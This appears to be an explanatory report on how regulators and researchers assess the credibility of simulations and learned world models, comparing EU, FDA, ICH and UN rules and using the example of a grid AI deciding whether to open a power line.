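*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how EU authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers may use simulation as part of their case, especially for scenarios that are hard to stage on a test track or in traffic. They must show that their simulation tools are credible, and the result of that assessment sets the limits within which the tools can support approval. Unlike the FDA's device guidance, these requirements apply to any simulation model, including learned ones.

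A "criticality assessment" determines how much of this scrutiny a tool needs. The assessor considers the consequences for human safety, for example by using the severity classes of ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. They also consider how far the simulated results influence the driving system. These two factors resemble decision consequence and model influence. Some tools clearly need a full credibility assessment, others need none, and the assessor decides for those in between. The Commission gives no chart showing which combinations of the two factors lead to which outcome.

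The Commission also added a rule, with no equivalent in the FDA's guidance, that approval tests "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The tests can include simulations, manoeuvres on a track and driving on public roads. The approval authority has to conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, as far as they are relevant to where the vehicle will operate, and a simulation cannot replace any of them. In some of these physical tests, the vehicle has to avoid a dummy pedestrian crossing its lane at 5 km/h and a dummy cyclist crossing at 15 km/h.

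The EU rule caps model influence because simulation may never be the only support for an approval, however much proof the manufacturer has that the model is credible. The FDA's approach allows a manufacturer to rely on simulation alone if that proof is strong enough. The EU cap applies to the approval as a whole, but the evidence for a particular scenario can still come mainly from simulation. For conditions that nobody tests physically, the manufacturer only has to satisfy the authority that the vehicle stays under safe control.

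One argument for a cap is that it works even when everyone has misjudged the model. A high grade leads to more scrutiny of the simulation, but the people scrutinizing it can share the developers' blind spots. Their beliefs don't affect whether the vehicle on the track brakes for the dummy or hits it. However, a cap limits an excellent model as much as a poor one. It also does little good if the physical test is a formality, which may be why the Commission lists minimum tests and has the authority choose the speeds, targets and road curvature.

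The rule has remained unchanged through one revision. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking to prepare for approving such vehicles in unlimited numbers. Until then, a small-series scheme had limited each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. The Commission added more test scenarios for parking but did not change the criticality assessment or the bar on simulation-only approval.

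### Grading the grid case

No regulator reviews the request to open the transmission line, so the duty engineer has to do the grading. A usable question of interest would be, "If we open this line at the proposed time, will the region have a blackout within twelve hours, given the worst weather forecasters consider plausible?" This is better than "Is the grid safe?", which is too broad, or "Did any rollout end in a blackout?", which is about the model.

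The engineer also needs to know what will happen if the line stays in service. M15 advises assessing each question separately in such cases. The operating records contain thousands of hours with the line in service and very few with it open, so the same model might deserve trust on one question and not on the other.

For opening the line, the context of use is a simulation of the twelve hours by the world model, in which the share of rollouts that end in a blackout determines whether the engineer goes ahead. The model's influence is high because no other evidence enters the decision. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high, because it could cause a blackout like Europe's in 2006. The model risk is therefore high, and in the EU's terms the model would be a clear candidate for a full credibility assessment.

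Now suppose that another operator, working independently of the AI, runs a conventional power-flow study with the line open. The study covers the forecast demand and wind for all twelve hours, tests the loss of each other component in turn, and finds no overloads. The consequence of a wrong decision is the same as before. But the rollouts now carry much less of the weight, and the case resembles Drug B. The FDA's draft and M15 would lead to roughly these grades:

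| Grounds for opening the line | Influence of the rollouts | Consequence | Model risk, FDA draft | Model risk, ICH M15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts only | High | High | High | High |
| Rollouts and a power-flow study of the first hour | Medium | High | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Rollouts and a power-flow study of all twelve hours | Low | High | Medium | Medium, or high if the consequence drives the rating |

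The earlier arithmetic shows why the grade should fall. In that example, doubt about the model added 1 percentage point to the risk of a blackout. If the study would stop the engineer in three out of four cases where acting on a wrong model would cause a blackout, that doubt would add only 0.25 percentage points, even though the model itself is unchanged.

A study lowers the influence of the rollouts only if it could change the decision. To check this, the engineer can ask whether the study alone would justify opening the line. If it would, the rollouts have low influence. If the study was inconclusive and the clean rollouts decided the matter, their influence is still high. The study also has to be independent of the rollouts in the relevant ways. If both start from the AI's own estimate of the grid's condition, for example, a mistake in that estimate will affect both.

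Even the full study does not reduce the model risk to low, because the consequence of a wrong decision stays high. To lower the risk further, the engineer would have to make a wrong decision less harmful, for example by having crews and reserve power ready before the line opens.

A rule like the EU's would be stricter still. Because a power-flow study is also a computer simulation, an engineer with 10,000 rollouts and an excellent study would still be relying solely on simulations, and would need at least one observation of the real grid. Records of an earlier opening of the same line might be enough, or operators might run a short trial in which they open the line for ten minutes in calm weather, measure how the flows change and close it again. The trial would not show what the storm will do, but it would reveal whether the model predicts power flowing down the wrong lines.

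### Grades that an applicant can shade

This approach depends on honest ratings of influence and consequence, and the applicant is usually the first to make them. Neither M15 nor the FDA's draft defines a threshold between low and medium. Brent Craven, an FDA staff member on the webinar panel, said that justifying how much assessment a model needs is "somewhat subjective sometimes", and that even V&V 40 offers no way to quantify the resulting credibility. The device guidance also lets manufacturers define their own scales of rigour.

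A company that wanted its grid AI in use quickly could reduce the proof it has to supply without making a false statement. It could describe a superficial power-flow check as "considerable" independent evidence and rate the influence of the rollouts as low. It could narrow the question of interest to the first hour after the switching, when little is likely to go wrong. Or it could rate the consequence as medium on the grounds that most switching operations end well and harm is therefore improbable.

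Regulators mainly respond by asking to see the plan before the results. In a Q-Submission, the FDA can object to the question, the context of use or the grade while they are still easy to change. In the AI draft, the FDA "strongly encourages" companies to discuss the model risk and the plan with it early. Under M15, developers should write down their analysis plan before they see the data or run the analysis, and justify any later changes. A company that has committed to 20 comparisons with real switching operations can't easily drop the three that went badly. The company also has to give reasons for each rating, so a reviewer who knows power grids can dispute specific reasons.

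This works well against shading after the fact, but less well against a grade that was too low from the start, since a reviewer may accept it. The early discussions are also voluntary, and FDA guidance documents generally have no legal force. Even with an agreed plan, a manufacturer whose model misses some of the plan's goals may still argue in step 8 that the results are good enough. Sometimes that will be true, but a manufacturer with a bad model would make the same argument. The EU leaves less to the applicant, because the authority picks the test conditions and the ban on simulation-only approval applies whatever the grade.

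Timing is also a problem for the grid. A device manufacturer can wait for the FDA's comments, but the duty engineer has a few hours and nobody to send a plan to. The grid operator and its regulator would have to agree on the question, the grade and the required evidence for line openings in general, long before the storm. On the night, the engineer would only have to check that the agreement covers this kind of opening and that the independent study exists.

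## Verification of a simulation

An agreement between the grid operator and its regulator would have to list what the developers must prove about their simulation. For medical devices, the FDA recommends evidence from both parts of verification, along with evidence that the model can reproduce real-world data. Verification doesn't require real-world observations, so an engineer could verify a model of a grid that nobody has built.

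### Bugs, numerical error and sensitivity

A physics-based simulation starts from equations and parameters. Code verification checks that the software implements them correctly. Even correct software usually cannot solve the equations exactly, because it computes in small steps of time or space. Calculation verification estimates the resulting error.

Suppose that opening the line pushes more current through a neighbouring one, whose wire warms from 50°C towards 80°C. With the temperature *T* in degrees and the time *t* in minutes, a simple model is:

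d*T*/d*t* = (80 − *T*)/10

The exact solution, *T* = 80 − 30e^(−*t*/10), gives 68.96°C after ten minutes. A simple simulator instead assumes that the wire keeps warming at the same rate throughout each step. With five-minute steps it goes from 50 to 65 and then to 72.5°C. Shorter steps do better:

| Time step | Calculated temperature after ten minutes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 72.50°C | 3.54°C |
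| 2.5 minutes | 70.51°C | 1.54°C |
| 1.25 minutes | 69.69°C | 0.73°C |
| 0.625 minutes | 69.32°C | 0.35°C |

Each halving of the step roughly halves the error, as theory predicts for this method. The error can change a decision. Suppose the wire's limit is 70°C and operators plan to close the line again after ten minutes. With five-minute steps, the simulator would report an overload, although in the exact solution the wire stays just below its limit. With 25-minute steps, the calculated temperature jumps to 125°C, falls to 12.5°C and swings further with every step.

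If a programmer typed 12 instead of 10, the results would still settle as the steps got shorter, but near the wrong value, 66.96°C. An engineer who checked only that they settled would miss the bug, so code verification also includes comparison with exact solutions. Most realistic simulations have no exact solution, so engineers test the code on simplified cases that have one. They then estimate the error in the full simulation by comparing runs with different steps. In the table, the last two runs differ by 0.37°C, close to the true error of 0.35°C.

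If the real wire warms more slowly than the equation predicts, the software can pass all these checks and still give the wrong temperature.

The European Commission asks for all of these checks in its rules for driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must document how they looked for flaws in the code, for example by comparing its results with exact solutions. They must also try a wide enough range of inputs to find combinations that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic, and keep numerical errors too small to affect the later comparison with real vehicles.

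The Commission counts sensitivity analysis as a third part of verification. It measures how much the outputs change when an input or parameter changes. In the wire example, increasing the 10 in the equation by 10 percent lowers the ten-minute temperature by about 1°C. Increasing the total warming of 30°C by 10 percent raises it by almost 2°C. The engineer should therefore take more care over the current and the cooling wind, which determine the final temperature. Manufacturers must identify the most critical parameters in this way and show that they calibrated those parameters by robust methods.

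If a model uses random numbers, the manufacturer must also describe how much its results vary and be able to rerun any simulation exactly. Software usually generates random numbers by a formula from a starting value, called a seed, so the manufacturer can repeat a run if it has saved the seed, the starting state and the version of the model. The Commission also requires manufacturers to store every version that produced data for certification. On the grid, saving these records would let the duty engineer replay, step by step, the rollout that came closest to a blackout.

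### What is left to check in a trained network

A trained network is not based on written equations, so its software is correct if it computes what the network's weights define. Those weights can encode a false rule. For example, if operators opened lines only when demand was low, so the neighbouring lines always had spare capacity, the network might learn that opening a line is harmless at any level of demand, and software that computed this false rule would still be correct.

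Halving the time step no longer helps either. The grid model learned to predict five minutes ahead, and the developers could train a second network to predict two and a half minutes ahead. But because there is no exact solution for the two networks to approach, agreement between them would show only that they had learned similar things from the same records.

In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) describe testing with a learned world model as an inversion of trust. Engineers normally use a simulator they trust to test a driving policy they do not, but here the simulator is itself in doubt. They argue that the established procedures for accrediting simulators all assume a physics-based one. That seems slightly too strong for the EU rules, which cover any simulation model and define verification as compliance with specifications in mathematical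 models "or other constructs". A developer could therefore specify properties that the predictions must have and test for those.

The developers can test the training code by generating artificial records with a power-flow simulator, training a network on them with the same code, and checking whether it reproduces the simulator's known equations. This is the nearest equivalent to comparison with an exact solution. It could expose a mislabelled column, or a bug that gives the network readings from after the moment it is predicting. But it provides no evidence about what the network trained on the real records has learned.

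A simulation can be hard to repeat exactly because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and graphics processors may change the order between runs. Within a rollout, a tiny difference can determine whether a power line trips. Developers can often force a fixed order, but this makes the simulation slower. They can also rerun the rollouts with more decimal places. If the share of rollouts with blackouts changes noticeably, the calculation is numerically unstable.

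A program can also check all 1.44 million predicted steps against a physical law: the power flowing into each substation must equal the power flowing out plus what is used or lost there. A model that fails this check is wrong, but a wrong model can also pass. Suppose the opened line carried 300 megawatts, which must now flow through lines A and B, and A has room for only 150. A prediction that sends 100 through A and 200 through B passes the check, and so does one that sends 200 through A and 100 through B, which would overload A.

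Sensitivity analysis also has to change. In a physics model, a parameter such as a line's resistance has a physical meaning, and an engineer knows how uncertain it is. A single weight in a neural network usually has no such meaning, so it makes more sense to vary the inputs. If a tiny rise in the forecast wind raises the share of runs that end in a blackout from zero to 30 percent, someone should investigate. The jump could still be correct, because protection equipment on a real grid disconnects lines at fixed thresholds.

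The proposed action is also an input to the simulation. Oefinger and colleagues argue that a world model should at least produce different rollouts for meaningfully different actions. If the grid model's predictions are the same whether the line is open or closed, 10,000 clean rollouts are no evidence that opening it is safe. Oefinger and colleagues tested two driving models, Vista and Epona, and found that the one that generated better-looking video was worse at following the commanded actions. A model that produces different rollouts for different actions may still predict their effects incorrectly.

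### From sampling to proof

Each of these checks covers only the cases that someone tries, whereas a formal proof covers every case in a defined set. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring developers of powerful AI systems to supply guarantees of this kind. The approach combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, such as "no customer loses power within twelve hours". The verifier produces a proof that the AI's action meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

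Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models and verifiers by how much safety they would provide. World models range from level 0 to 5. A trained black-box simulator like the grid AI's is at level 1. Level 3 is a model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model formally verified to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Verifiers range from level 0 to 10. Tests that fill a template with random values are at level 3, and the 10,000 rollouts belong roughly there. Dalrymple and colleagues think that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

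Proofs suit a duty engineer with a few hours, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. The engineer could accept a proof without understanding it or trusting the AI that found it, but would still have to trust the world model and the specification.

### A proof with a learned camera

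*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives such proofs for four small control tasks. In one, a car has to stop close behind a stationary vehicle without hitting it. A neural network sets the brakes based on a camera image, and known equations then give the car's next position and speed. No equation gives the camera image, so Geng and colleagues trained a second network to generate it from the car's state. They call this network a deterministic world model because the same state always produces the same image.

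Reachability analysis follows a whole range of starting states at once. From a range of distances and speeds, it computes limits on every pixel of the images the camera network could generate. It uses those limits to calculate how hard the controller could brake, and then the range of possible distances and speeds at the next step. Repeating this for 20 steps gives a "tube" that contains every path the simulated car could take from those starting states. If the whole tube meets the requirement, so does every one of those paths.

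The limits are wider than necessary, so the tube also contains paths the simulated car could never take. When only part of the tube meets the requirement, the computer splits the starting range and tries again. Splitting along the variable that most affected the controller's actions often worked best. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart, this cut the unresolved share of starting states from 21.9 to 8.2 percent.

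Earlier methods used image generators with a random input. A proof then has to cover every value of that input, which greatly widens the range of possible images. With the deterministic network, the tubes were 2 to 637 times smaller.

The table shows how much of the starting range the method settled within 400 or 800 seconds, depending on the task. "Settled" means it proved that the requirement either always holds or always fails. The last column shows how far the simulated paths drifted when the learned camera replaced the original, as a share of each variable's range.

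| Task | Starting range settled | Average drift |
|---|---|---|
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | 99.0% | 0.07% |
| Swinging a pendulum | 95.7% | 0.08% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 91.8% | 0.80% |
| Braking behind a stationary vehicle | 44.5% | 4.45% |

The braking task is the closest to a real safety problem, and it has the worst result in both columns. Its proofs cover two seconds of driving. Geng and colleagues state that their proofs hold only for the system with the learned camera, and they leave extending them to the real system for future work. If a proof shows that the simulated car stops just short of the other vehicle, a drift of a few percent could cause a collision. Even the original camera images in these tasks came from simulators.

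The grid would be much harder to verify. Geng and colleagues had equations for the physics and learned only the camera view, whereas the grid AI learned the physics itself. A proof would have to cover 144 steps, each with a learned prediction, and account for random gusts and faults. It would probably put an upper limit on the probability of a blackout rather than rule one out.

Even a proof that no blackout can happen in the model would change the engineer's estimate very little. In the earlier example, the 10,000 clean rollouts left a total blackout risk of 1.03 percent, of which 1 percentage point came from the possibility that the model was wrong. The proof would remove the other 0.03 percentage points, as would an infinite number of clean rollouts. A proof can do somewhat more if it covers a range of starting states, because it then allows for errors in the grid's sensors as long as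 the true state is within that range.

### The dispute over whether proofs help

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues that a proof relative to a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds adds that proofs often treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, and that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for current tools. By comparison, the two networks in each of Geng and colleagues' tasks have about 70,000 parameters in total, based on the reported layer sizes.

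In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software would not fail because of certain internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 percent of the failure risk to software, so even perfect code would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

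Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose that a proof covers *n* steps and that the chance of the model being wrong at each step is at most ε. The action is then safe in the real world with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For the grid's 144 steps, an ε of one in a thousand gives a guarantee of only about 87 percent. A guarantee of 99 percent needs an ε of about one in 14,000. The formula usefully makes the assumption explicit, but the proof does not supply the value of ε.

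They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This may be true of a very capable AI that intends harm, but the argument doesn't apply to a grid AI that causes a blackout because its world model is poor.

Nora Ammann, one of their co-authors, gives a better reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). A model does not have to be exact as long as its predictions are true. It can predict that a line will carry between 180 and 260 megawatts rather than exactly 210. If the grid stays up for every value in that range, the engineer does not need to know which one is right. Ammann also recommends monitoring the real system and switching to a cautious backup if readings fall outside the predicted range.

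With a backup, the proof can also cover a much shorter time. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier looks only a couple of steps ahead and checks that the backup could still bring the system to safety. For the grid, the proof would only have to show that for the next ten minutes, say, operators could still close the line and restore a safe state, instead of covering the whole storm. Someone would have to repeat the check throughout the twelve hours, and operators would have to be able to close the line quickly in a storm.

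Hatfield-Dodds replied that it is "risible" to claim that such ranges can be both true and narrow enough to prove anything useful. Hatfield-Dodds also thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, though it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But if a guarantee depends on stated assumptions, engineers have good reason to monitor those assumptions.

The first point depends on the system. Ammann considers electrical grids a good fit because scientists understand them well. That is plausible for the flow of power through intact lines, where engineers can calculate limits from established equations, but much less so for predicting which insulators will fail in high wind. A range of predicted outcomes wide enough to cover every possible failure would include a blackout. Ammann's argument also supports using a model built from equations rather than one like the grid AI's.

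The largest public effort in this area is a £59 million programme that Dalrymple directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the programme originally set out to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so it would expand the tools that any AI could use for modelling and proof instead of paying for specialised AI systems. The programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, now describes a future in which fleets of AI agents model and verify critical systems. Proofs about a power grid could then take much less work to produce, but engineers will still have to measure how real grids behave to know whether the ranges in those proofs are wide enough.

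## Validation against the real world

To validate a model, engineers might compare its predictions with laboratory tests of one device or with a recording of a whole power grid breaking apart. Standards bodies and regulators grade these comparisons mostly by how many there are, how closely they resemble the intended use, and how large a disagreement is acceptable for the decision.

### Fitting a model and testing it

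Calibration is adjusting a model's parameters until its outputs match a set of measurements. Validation requires measurements that weren't used for calibration. In the webinar on its device guidance, the FDA said that a good calibration result can sometimes support a model's credibility, though often only as a complement to validation.

Suppose engineers measure the warming wire from the earlier example and read 50°C at the start, 60°C after five minutes and 68°C after ten. Two quite different formulas fit these readings, with *t* in minutes:

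*T* = 50 + 50(1 − 0.8^(*t*/5))

*T* = 50 + 2.2*t* − 0.04*t*²

Both formulas reproduce all three temperatures exactly. After 30 minutes, the upper formula gives 86.9°C and the lower one gives 80°C. After an hour, the lower one gives 38°C, which would make the wire colder than when it started. The engineers could not detect this problem from the calibration data, but one new reading at 30 minutes would distinguish the two formulas. If they then adjusted a formula to fit that reading, it would become calibration data and they would need another reading for validation.

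Training a neural network is calibration with millions of parameters. However closely the grid AI reproduces the ten years of operating records it was trained on, the match is only evidence of calibration. To validate it, its developers have to keep some records out of training. They should hold back whole storms rather than readings chosen at random. A reading at 14:05 is usually almost the same as the one at 14:00, so a network trained on one is barely tested by the other.

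### Kinds of evidence and their levels

The table lists the eight categories of evidence in the FDA's device guidance. The right-hand column suggests what each might mean for the grid AI.

| Category | What it shows | Possible equivalent for the grid AI |
|---|---|---|
| Code verification | The software correctly implements the mathematical model | The training code recovers known equations from artificial records |
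| Calibration | The model fits the data that engineers tuned it on | Agreement with the records the network learned from |
| Bench-test validation | Predictions agree with laboratory tests | Agreement with tests of one generator or protection relay |
| In vivo validation | Predictions agree with measurements in animals or patients | Agreement with a recorded disturbance on the real grid |
| Population-based validation | A group of virtual patients resembles a real population, without any match between individuals | Line trips are as frequent in the rollouts as in the real grid |
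| Emergent behaviour | The model reproduces a known phenomenon that nobody built into it | Voltage collapses unfold realistically, although the records contain none |
| Plausibility | There are good reasons for the equations, assumptions and inputs | Very little, because the network contains no equations |
| Error and uncertainty estimates for the final simulations | The results that answer the question are numerically sound, with a known spread | The spread of results across the 10,000 rollouts |

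The FDA does not intend the categories as a ranking, and it allows other kinds of evidence. Still, the categories differ greatly in what they could reveal about the line. The 10,000 clean rollouts belong in the bottom row.

Evidence within a category can be strong or weak. V&V 40, the engineering standard that the FDA built on, lists 13 "credibility factors" and suggests levels for each. One factor is test samples, the number of physical specimens in a validation experiment. The lowest level is a single specimen, the middle level is several, and the highest is a statistically relevant number.

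Suppose a model predicts that an implant will bend by 1.00 mm under a certain load, but engineers test one and it bends by 1.04 mm. They can't tell whether the model is slightly wrong or the implant is slightly unusual. They test five and get an average of 1.03 mm with a standard deviation of 0.03 mm. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true average runs from 0.99 to 1.07 mm, so the model could still be exactly right. With 50 implants and the same average and spread, the interval narrows to between 1.02 and 1.04 mm. Now the engineers know that the model underestimates the bending by about 3 percent, and can decide whether that matters.

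In the FDA's example, a medium model risk could justify the intermediate level for test samples. A high risk, as for the grid AI when rollouts are its only evidence, would point towards the top level. But testing 50 implants under the wrong load would also reach the top level, so V&V 40 grades the test conditions separately. It also has a factor for how relevant the validation is to the context of use. The four calm-weather openings in the earlier example would count as several samples in poor test conditions.

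NASA has a broader scale in its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009. The 2016 revision, which version B replaced in 2024, has eight factors: the pedigree of the data behind the model, verification, validation, the pedigree of the inputs to a particular run, uncertainty, the robustness of the results, the model's history of use, and how well its developers manage it. Each has levels from 0 to 4. For validation, they are roughly these:

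| Level | Agreement that the developers have shown | What it would take for opening the line in a storm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not enough evidence to say | Rollouts only |
| 1 | The concept fits the problem and agrees with available references | Grid engineers find the predicted flows reasonable |
| 2 | Key outputs agree with data from a sufficiently similar system | Correct predictions for similar lines on another grid |
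| 3 | Key outputs agree with data from the real system in a representative environment | Correct predictions for this line in strong winds |
| 4 | All outputs agree with data from the real system over its full range of operation | Correct predictions for this line throughout the range of possible storms |

The grade depends on the use, so the same model could be near level 4 for predicting tomorrow's flows with every line in service but at level 0 for predicting the effects of the proposed action.

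NASA developed the standard after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. A piece of foam had struck the wing during launch, and while the crew was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board estimated that the foam had about 400 times the volume of the pieces used to calibrate and validate Crater. The model predicted deep damage, but engineers discounted this because Crater had tended to overestimate damage from smaller debris and they expected the dense layer of the heat-resistant tiles to limit the damage. The wing failed during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died. The engineers could not judge from Crater's record with small debris whether its prediction for a much larger piece was reliable.

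### A simulator that replaced animals

Regulators have sometimes let a well-validated simulation replace physical tests. People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin, but too much can cause seizures or death. An automated system measures glucose under the skin and uses an algorithm to set the dose from an insulin pump. Developers used to test such algorithms on animals before trying them on people. In January 2008, the FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for those animal trials.

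*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The developers based its equations for glucose and insulin on detailed measurements of 204 people without diabetes after a meal, then adapted the equations to type 1 diabetes. The simulator also imitates the sensor errors and pump limits of real devices, so an algorithm has to cope with both.

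The developers checked the virtual patients in three ways. They compared how strongly insulin lowered glucose across the virtual and real populations, simulated glucose traces with those from clinical studies of children, and the simulator with studies in which doctors had deliberately lowered adults' glucose to a moderately dangerous level. Much of this is population-based validation, which requires the 100 virtual children to vary in about the way real children do, but doesn't require any of them to match a particular child.

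The simulator can eliminate bad algorithms and test the rest under extreme conditions, cheaply and without hurting anyone. But the FDA did not let it replace trials in humans, and Kovatchev and colleagues likewise wrote that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in patients.

This is encouraging for simulation, but less so for the grid AI. The animal trials were themselves only a rough stand-in for human patients, so the simulator had a modest standard to meet. More importantly, an algorithm that passed went on to a clinic, where doctors could watch the patient's glucose and take over from the pump. An error in the simulator would probably have shown up there. The grid AI has no such supervised trial between its rollouts and the storm.

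The developers also widened the simulator's envelope, the range of conditions, actions and time spans within which its predictions have been shown to hold. The 2008 version was meant for single meals. An update that the FDA accepted in 2013 improved how the simulator modeled low glucose and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Researchers compared this update with 96 post-meal traces from 24 patients. A 2018 version extended the simulator from one meal to a whole day, after studies showed that a patient's response to insulin changes between morning and evening. The 2008 version would have run a test of overnight control just as smoothly, but a developer who used it that way would have been relying on it outside its envelope.

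### How close is close enough

The European Commission requires a manufacturer of driverless vehicles to keep a "pedigree", a record that traces the data used to validate the simulation, and to show that those data cover everything the simulation is supposed to represent. The manufacturer must also document how it calibrated the model and consider how gaps, noise and sensor errors affect the parameters. For the grid AI, a pedigree might show that operators logged planned line openings to the minute but emergency ones only to the nearest hour. The network would then have learned from records in which flows seem to change before the line opens.

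Next, the manufacturer chooses what to compare, such as how often a simulated camera detects a pedestrian, how a car's position changes over time, or when the car begins to brake. The manufacturer sets a threshold for how closely the simulation must match reality, explains why it suits the purpose of the test, and shows that the simulation meets it.

The Commission gives no numerical threshold, which is reasonable because a single threshold would be too strict for some tests and too loose for others. If a simulator's stopping distances are usually within half a metre of the real ones, it is accurate enough for a test in which the simulated car stops five metres before a pedestrian, but not for one in which the car stops 30 centimetres away. As with the risk grade, though, the authority should ask to see the threshold for each test before the results.

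Manufacturers may validate the parts of a simulation (such as the brakes, the road and the radar) separately, test the integrated system, or do both. Separate tests make it easier to find the source of an error, but they can miss errors that arise when the parts interact, for example if heavy braking tilts the car and changes what the radar detects.

The European Commission then asks for an uncertainty analysis in two phases. The manufacturer first estimates the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, then carries it through the simulation to find out how uncertain the results are. Where possible, it should separate aleatory uncertainty, which more knowledge cannot reduce, from epistemic uncertainty, which better data can reduce. If the results are too uncertain, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin.

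The Commission does not prescribe a formula for the margin, but a simple calculation shows how one could work. Suppose that, once the line opens, the grid AI predicts a flow of 260 megawatts on a neighbouring line rated for 300. Random changes in demand give the prediction a standard deviation of 10 megawatts. The engineers' ignorance of how the flow will redistribute adds another 20. If the two are independent, the total is:

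√(10² + 20²) ≈ 22 megawatts

With a margin of two standard deviations, the engineer has to plan for about 305 megawatts, and the line fails the test. If a short trial opening reduced the epistemic part of the uncertainty to 5 megawatts and left the central prediction unchanged, the total uncertainty would be about 11 megawatts. The engineer would then plan for about 282 megawatts, which is within the line's rating.

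The spread of the 10,000 rollouts reflects much of the aleatory uncertainty but not the epistemic uncertainty, because all of them use the same trained network. To estimate uncertainty about a model's structure, the Commission suggests comparing different modelling approaches. For the grid AI, that could mean comparing the network with a conventional power-flow model, which is less likely than a second network to share the first one's gaps.

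The approval authority assesses the manufacturer's documents and may use physical tests to check the complete simulation tool or to audit it later. These checks are separate from the minimum set of physical tests that every vehicle has to pass. A grid regulator with the same power could have the AI predict the effect of opening a line, then have the operator open it on a quiet afternoon and compare the result with the prediction.

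### The United Nations rules of June 2026

In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving and its companion, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must make sure their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria.

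Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries that apply its vehicle regulations six months to object. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The global regulation works through national law. As NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains, each country in a separate agreement, including the United States, is expected to begin a process for adopting all or part of it, and has to give notice if it decides that it cannot. (NHTSA is the US road-safety regulator.)

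Both regulations put less weight on fixed tests than older vehicle rules do. According to GlobalAutoRegs' record of the negotiations, *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one of the drafting group's chairs said at a March meeting that the regulations rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after launch than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

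The draft global regulation mostly requires manufacturers to document their simulations. Elliot London goes through the draft in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*. Manufacturers must describe the scope, limitations and assumptions of their simulation tools, along with the sources of uncertainty. They must also document estimates of numerical error and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. The draft sets no minimum accuracy, but it requires the quality of a simulation to be proportionate to the risk. London works for a company that sells driving simulators and would benefit from high standards. Even so, London thinks a general accuracy threshold would be hard to define, because accuracy depends heavily on how engineers configure each tool.

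The wording on scope was under discussion until the end. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a proposal from 10 June that would add a paragraph requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. In April, the European Commission had proposed an explanation of how assessors should choose scenarios for their own confirmatory tests. According to *ADS*, virtual tests under this explanation are expected to stay within the tool's scope and capability. This is the same idea as an envelope, so an assessor needs the manufacturer's account of the tool's limits before running any tests.

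Assessors also have to judge simulation, track tests and road tests together. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes Regulation 185 as requiring their combined coverage to be "sufficient to support the ADS [automated driving system] safety case claims". Coverage is how fully the tests represent the situations a vehicle will meet, including those at the edge of its permitted conditions. The manufacturer decides how coverage is measured and what the target is, and has to defend both decisions.

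Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, reads this to mean that evidence from one kind of test can close a gap in another. That is sensible when a track test makes up for a weak simulation. Using simulation to make up for missing real tests is risky, because manufacturers will most want to do it where real tests are dangerous or impractical, and those are often the situations in which nobody has been able to check the simulation.

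The United Nations' guidance on interpreting the rules is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) reports that the World Forum may adopt it in March 2027, a few weeks after Regulation 185 is due to take effect. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the United Kingdom pointed out in an autumn paper that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. Credibility and testing are on the agenda for the next phase of work.

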